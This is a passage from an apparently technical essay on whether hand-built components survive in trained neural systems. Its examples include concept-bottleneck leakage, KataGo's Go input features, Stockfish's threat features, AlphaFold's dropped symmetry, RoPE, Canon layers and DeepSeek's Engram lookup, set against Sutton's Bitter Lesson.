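Units can carry extra information most easily when they output scores instead of a plain yes or no. Scores of 0.02 and 0.07 both mean "probably not", but the difference between them can pass other information to the next layer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that did much better than chance at judging whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only two active concepts. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*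 (2025), a unit labelled "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that a person is male. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduces this leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

One sign of leakage is accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this excess. The measure does not work for models that have a separate route around the concepts, because such a route can legitimately raise accuracy above the limit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) likewise treats these side channels as a distinct source of leakage. Correcting a concept by hand can also expose leakage. If a person replaces a score of 0.07 with the correct value of 0, the hidden information disappears, and the model's answer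 may get worse.

### Restoring the intended role

All these systems share a weakness because the loss measures only their combined result. If a change in the learned part leaves that result the same, the loss doesn't favor the intended arrangement, and the fixed part may be bypassed or repurposed. For example, flipping both bits leaves their XOR unchanged, a flexible "count" can make up for a useless "find", and a learned correction can restore the gravity that a wrong value of ω removes.

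Defenders of hybrid systems can reply that this problem comes from the training signal and that designers can often fix it. The evidence largely supports them. Training on products as well as sums made the digit concepts almost perfect. Supervising the text modules improved them without making the answers worse, much as labelled operands helped the frozen calculator in Llama. In physics, the known equation can generate the labels with almost no extra work.

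But a unit trained with labels for its concept can still carry other information, as leakage shows. The labels can also reduce accuracy on the main task, by about three points in the driving experiment, so a developer who cares only about that accuracy has a reason to leave them out.

The benefit may appear only when the task changes. Subramanian and colleagues trained their text network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. In the image task, however, networks with more faithful modules did not generalise better to new combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best.

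## Hand-made features in systems people use

Engineers often decide themselves whether to keep a hand-made component, by comparing successive versions of a product over several years. They keep it if it improves the system enough to justify the resources it uses. A component that lasts through many versions is therefore probably worth having, though engineers may also keep one because too many other parts depend on it.

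Removing a hand-made component is also hard to interpret, because engineers usually change the computing power, the training data and the rest of the design between versions too. Controlled comparisons, in which engineers train the same system with and without the component, are the most informative. They measure what the component contributes to training, but they don't show whether the finished network depends on it.

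### Go with and without built-in knowledge

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Those empty points are the group's *liberties*, and early Go networks received liberty counts as input. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) tested how much hand-made features helped networks predict the next move in recorded games. A network with all the features was right 36.77% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.65% without the liberties and to 33.45% without any of the features. The single omission that reduced accuracy most, to 34.95%, was a constraint that preserved the board's mirror symmetry but contained no knowledge of Go strategy.

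DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had 48 input features in the network that proposed moves, according to *CH-Go* (2023). Its successor used only the positions of the black and white stones as input. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that, after three days of playing against itself, the successor won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

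AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without hand-made input features, but this doesn't measure how much those features had helped earlier versions, because other things changed too. AlphaGo Zero also learned without human games, merged two networks into one and stopped playing out random games to judge positions. Silver and Hassabis credit the new training algorithm with most of the improvement. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), extended the approach to chess and shogi, using a network in place of the handcrafted evaluation functions in earlier programs. The rules of each game and the tree search were still built in.

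KataGo, an open-source program that also learns by playing itself, provided a controlled comparison. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, put some of the hand-made inputs back. Of the 18 values that KataGo's network receives for each point on the board, nine describe liberties, areas that are safe from capture, and *ladders*. A ladder is a chase that can run across the board, and a single distant stone can decide its outcome. A convolutional network combines nearby points first, so it needs many layers to connect that stone to the chase.

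Wu then trained KataGo for about two days without these inputs. This version was rated 1168 Elo, compared with 1329 for the full version. A gap of 161 points means the stronger player should score about 72%. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. It also lacked two small rules about passing at the end of the game, so the inputs may not account for the whole difference.

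Several changes that required less knowledge of Go had similar-sized effects. For example, removing a layer that summarises the whole board increased the training needed by a factor of 1.60. Wu concludes that AlphaZero succeeded without game-specific inputs but was "far from obsoleting them". The test stopped after two days, while KataGo's main run lasted 19 days, so the inputs may have mattered less by the end of that run.

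KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, and in September 2026 the project reported that training was going well. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Attention can connect distant points in a single layer, so the ladder inputs may now be less valuable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* gives some support for this, as adding transformer blocks to a convolutional network improved its handling of ladders and raised its win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9%. Repeating Wu's comparison on the new KataGo networks would show how much the hand-made inputs still contribute.

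### Chess evaluation

The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible moves and gives each resulting position a score. For years that score came from a formula written by people, with terms for matters such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. The formula did not disappear when a network arrived:

| Date | Change | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Network added beside the formula | about 100 Elo |
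| August 2020 | Formula kept for positions with unbalanced material | about 20 Elo |
| 2024, version 16.1 | Formula removed | up to 27 Elo for the whole release |
| November 2025 | "Threat" features added to the network's input | 2 to 14 Elo |
| February 2026 | Threats against kings removed | no loss detected |
| Version 19 | More threat features removed, pawn pairs added | up to 44 Elo for the whole release |

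The 2020 figures come from the Chessprogramming wiki, which dates the formula's removal to version 16 in 2023, but Stockfish's announcement dates it to version 16.1.

For a while, a hand-written rule chose between the network and the formula. It used the network for balanced positions and the formula for lopsided ones, where speed mattered more than precision. Version 16.1 gave much of the formula's remaining job to a second, smaller network, which evaluated easily decided positions quickly. Version 19 removed that network too because, according to Stockfish, it performed poorly in some positions.

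The developers then specified new inputs by hand. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reproduces their description of the threat features. Each one is a pair of pieces on particular squares, with the first attacking the second. A feature for "white knight on f3 attacks black pawn on e5" is either on or off, and its influence is learned during training.

The wins and losses in the developers' tests correspond to gains of about 2 Elo in fast games, 4 in longer ones and 7 in the longest. On ARM processors, the estimate for longer games was 13.9. These estimates are rough, partly because most tests stopped as soon as the result was clear enough, but they show no sign that the features became less useful when the engine had more time to search.

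Not all hand-made features were needed. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) records that removing the input features for threats against kings made a chess network 13 MB smaller. In 46,896 longer test games, the new version won 12,077 and lost 11,881. The network's older inputs already give each piece's position relative to a king, which may be why the extra features were unnecessary.

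### A relaxed symmetry in protein prediction

Rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, and DeepMind built this fact into AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system it published in 2021. The system's final module gave every amino acid its own position and orientation and compared points within those local frames, so rotating the whole protein rotated the prediction and changed nothing else.

AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, generates structures with a diffusion network, which starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. The network works directly on coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry. Its developers instead trained it on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure. They explained that simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module had reduced accuracy only slightly, and that the module's frames were awkward for molecules other than proteins.

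AlphaFold 3's developers gave up the guarantee of exact symmetry to get a simpler system that also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules. They kept another hand-designed geometric idea, a set of operations that update the relation between two parts of a molecule using each part's relation to a third.

### Sound, tokens and positions

Many speech recognisers still don't start from the raw sound wave. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, receives a *mel spectrogram*, which records how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands. A common formula for the mel scale is

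m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. The interval from 100 to 200 Hz covers 133 mels, and the interval from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers only 24, which is why the bands are narrower at low pitches. A later version of Whisper increased the number of bands to 128 but kept the scale.

Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, learns from the waveform instead of a mel spectrogram, and the trainable filters described earlier can adjust their bands, though they often change little during training. The mel spectrogram takes little computation and shortens the input. Whisper's original version turns the 480,000 samples in 30 seconds of sound into 240,000 numbers. The continued use of the mel spectrogram suggests that the loss of detail is usually acceptable, but not that mel spacing is the best choice.

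In a language model, a fixed *tokeniser* divides text into pieces, called tokens, before the network processes it. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces that often occur together, but people choose the merging procedure, the vocabulary size and special rules such as how to split numbers. Training can change the vector for each token but not the boundaries between tokens. Replacing the tokeniser of a finished model would invalidate its input and output vectors, so engineers have a reason to keep it even if they know its faults.

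Many language models also have a hand-written way to represent word order. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, treats the numbers in attention's query and key vectors as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. For one pair, with the query at position m and the key at position n, the contribution to the attention score is

|q| · |k| · cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between the two before rotation and θ is a fixed rate of turning. The score depends on the distance m − n and not on where the words stand in the document. Training cannot change θ, but it can put more or less of the query and key into each pair, and so decide which rates matter.

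RoPE has survived, but another component can do some of its work. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that models with no position encoding could match those with RoPE once they had a simple way to mix neighbouring tokens.

### Simple operations put back

Before neural networks replaced it, the standard language model was a table of *n-grams*, short sequences of words, with counts of what followed each one. Researchers have recently added versions of this idea to transformers.

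One hand-made feature is an attention head fixed to attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last n tokens. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once and the current word is "Mrs", a 1-gram head attends to "Dalloway". *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found that transformers develop such heads by themselves when they have to infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples, but that inserting hand-built ones still helped. On ordinary text, the hand-built heads reduced a transformer's *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, by 6.7%. In another architecture, heads for several values of n reduced perplexity four times as much as 1-gram heads alone.

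It may therefore still be worth building in a computation that training can find on its own. As with the transplanted adder, though, an n-gram head in the trained network may have been learned in training rather than inserted.

*Canon layers* are simpler still. At each position t, they add a weighted sum of the current vector and the three before it:

h′_t = h_t + w₀⊙h_t + w₁⊙h_(t−1) + w₂⊙h_(t−2) + w₃⊙h_(t−3)

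The weights w are trainable, with a separate value for every dimension. In "New York", the position for "York" can receive information about "New" without using an attention head. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, compared Llama-style models with and without these layers. Each score below is the better of two training runs:

| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
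|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 |

Canon layers add at most 0.15% more parameters and make each training step 2.1 to 3.3% longer. At 8 billion parameters, a model with Canon layers reached the same MMLU accuracy as one without them using about 30% fewer training tokens. The gain was generally too small to see in earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, so engineers who ran only tests of that size could have rejected the layers.

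The models with Canon layers also applied RoPE to only a quarter of the dimensions in each attention head, so the table shows the combined effect of both changes. In the earlier experiments, Canon layers with fixed random weights also produced large gains. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the direct route between neighbouring tokens, and the particular weights matter less.

The comparison also casts doubt on some more elaborate designs. Allen-Zhu tested *linear models*, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, corrects what is already in its memory, and it beat a simpler design that only accumulates information. When both had Canon layers, the difference nearly disappeared, so the correction mechanism may have helped mainly by mixing nearby tokens.

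### A lookup table with a learned gate

DeepSeek's *Engram* brings back the n-gram table itself, with learned vectors in place of counts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works. Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", and each word is one token:

1. Fixed rules convert tokens to a standard form, for instance by ignoring capital letters.
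2. Fixed hash functions turn "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales" into row numbers in several large tables.
3. The model looks up those rows, which contain vectors learned in training, and joins them into one vector e.
4. A gate compares e with the model's current state h.
5. The model adds the gated result to its residual stream.

The gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

where d is the length of h, W_K is a trained matrix, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, or if the hash functions have sent two different phrases to the same row, α can fall towards zero.

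Engineers fix how the model finds an entry, and training determines what the entry contains and when the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues also exempted the tables from weight decay, which would otherwise shrink a rare phrase's row between the phrase's appearances in training.

Their main comparison is between two models with the same total number of parameters, 26.7 billion, and the same computation per token. The baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small networks. For the Engram model, the researchers removed 17 of the 72 networks available for routing and used their parameters for tables. Validation loss fell from 1.634 to 1.622. MMLU rose from 57.4 to 60.4 (the abstract reports a larger gain of 3.4 points), and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 50.9 to 55.9. Scores on two tests of factual recall rose less, from 48.8 to 50.7 on TriviaQA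 and from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a memory for phrases can help with more than factual recall. With the lookup, the early layers don't need to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for other work. They found that the Engram model's representations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the baseline. This similarity is only indirect evidence that the network uses the lookup as intended.

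*Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that after training, the gate opens for local patterns such as multi-token names and fixed phrases, as its designers intended. This is some evidence that the trained model uses the feature, but as with ConViT's gates, it does not show that later layers use the result.

DeepSeek has since put Engram into a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters in two Engram modules, which now also look up sequences of four tokens. DeepSeek dropped the short convolution that followed the gate in the original design, because the improvement did not justify the added complexity. Qwen's version keeps a convolution there. *NGM* (2026) lists several other models with learned lookup memories and proposes one that needs no training, because it builds its phrase vectors from the token vectors the model already has.

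### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against building knowledge into AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective in the long run, by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling. In his account, researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation turn to human knowledge because it is one of the few ways left to improve their systems. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and general methods overtake the ones built on human knowledge.

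Sutton's claim is about which methods keep improving with scale. He accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so a single useful component doesn't refute the claim. His examples include chess, Go, speech and vision, and in vision he counts searching for edges among the discarded methods. He concludes that researchers should not build in ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, but should build in methods that can discover such things.

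The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days of Sutton's essay, in "A Better Lesson" (2019), that people design the general methods too. He pointed out that convolutional networks work well because people built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in an image. Sutton does mention convolution, as one of the few notions that modern vision systems retain. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much structure a method can contain and still count as general. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaled-up methods have kept outperforming the alternatives but asks for what range of problems the lesson holds.

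KataGo's hand-made inputs reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about 1.55. If the price of computation halved every two years, waiting 15 months would reduce the cost of training by the same factor. But engineers can wait and also keep the inputs, so falling prices alone are no reason to remove hand-made components. Engineers have a reason to remove one only if its benefit shrinks as training grows, or if it gets in the way of something better.

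The evidence is mixed on whether the gains shrink with scale. In the Canon layer experiments, doubling the training data for the smallest model reduced the gain on MMLU from 2.5 points to 1.3, but the average gain over 13 benchmarks fell only from 1.2 to 1.0. Allen-Zhu reports no sign that the saving in tokens shrinks with scale. AlphaFold fits the other condition better, because its built-in frames had made it harder to cover more kinds of molecule.

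### Do general operations last longer?

General operations that take little compute have not consistently outlasted components built on knowledge of a particular domain. Convolution and attention spread to many fields, while AlphaGo's inputs and Stockfish's formula disappeared. But the mel scale, which comes from the study of human hearing, has outlasted several generations of speech recogniser, and Stockfish's developers added chess-specific inputs five years after adopting a network. AlphaFold's designers gave up a symmetry that holds throughout physics, and DeepSeek dropped its short convolution within a year, although Canon layers perform nearly the same operation with good results elsewhere in the network. Canon layers and Engram are too new to count as long-lived.

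Whether a component survives seems to depend more on what it supplies than on how general it is. Stockfish's old formula scored the position, which a network could learn to do more accurately. Threat features, mel spectrograms and n-gram lookups supply information that the network uses to compute its own output, and training can give that information little weight if it doesn't help.

Even so, AlphaGo's inputs were of this kind, and DeepMind later did without them. Its main AlphaZero run for Go used about 41 years of processor time on specialised chips, while KataGo's main run used about 1.4 years on graphics cards. A project with less computing power has more to gain from supplying facts that its network would otherwise have to learn. Stockfish is limited instead by the time it can spend on each position. It searches more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, so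 its network has to be small, and extra training cannot give the network more time to work out which pieces are under attack.
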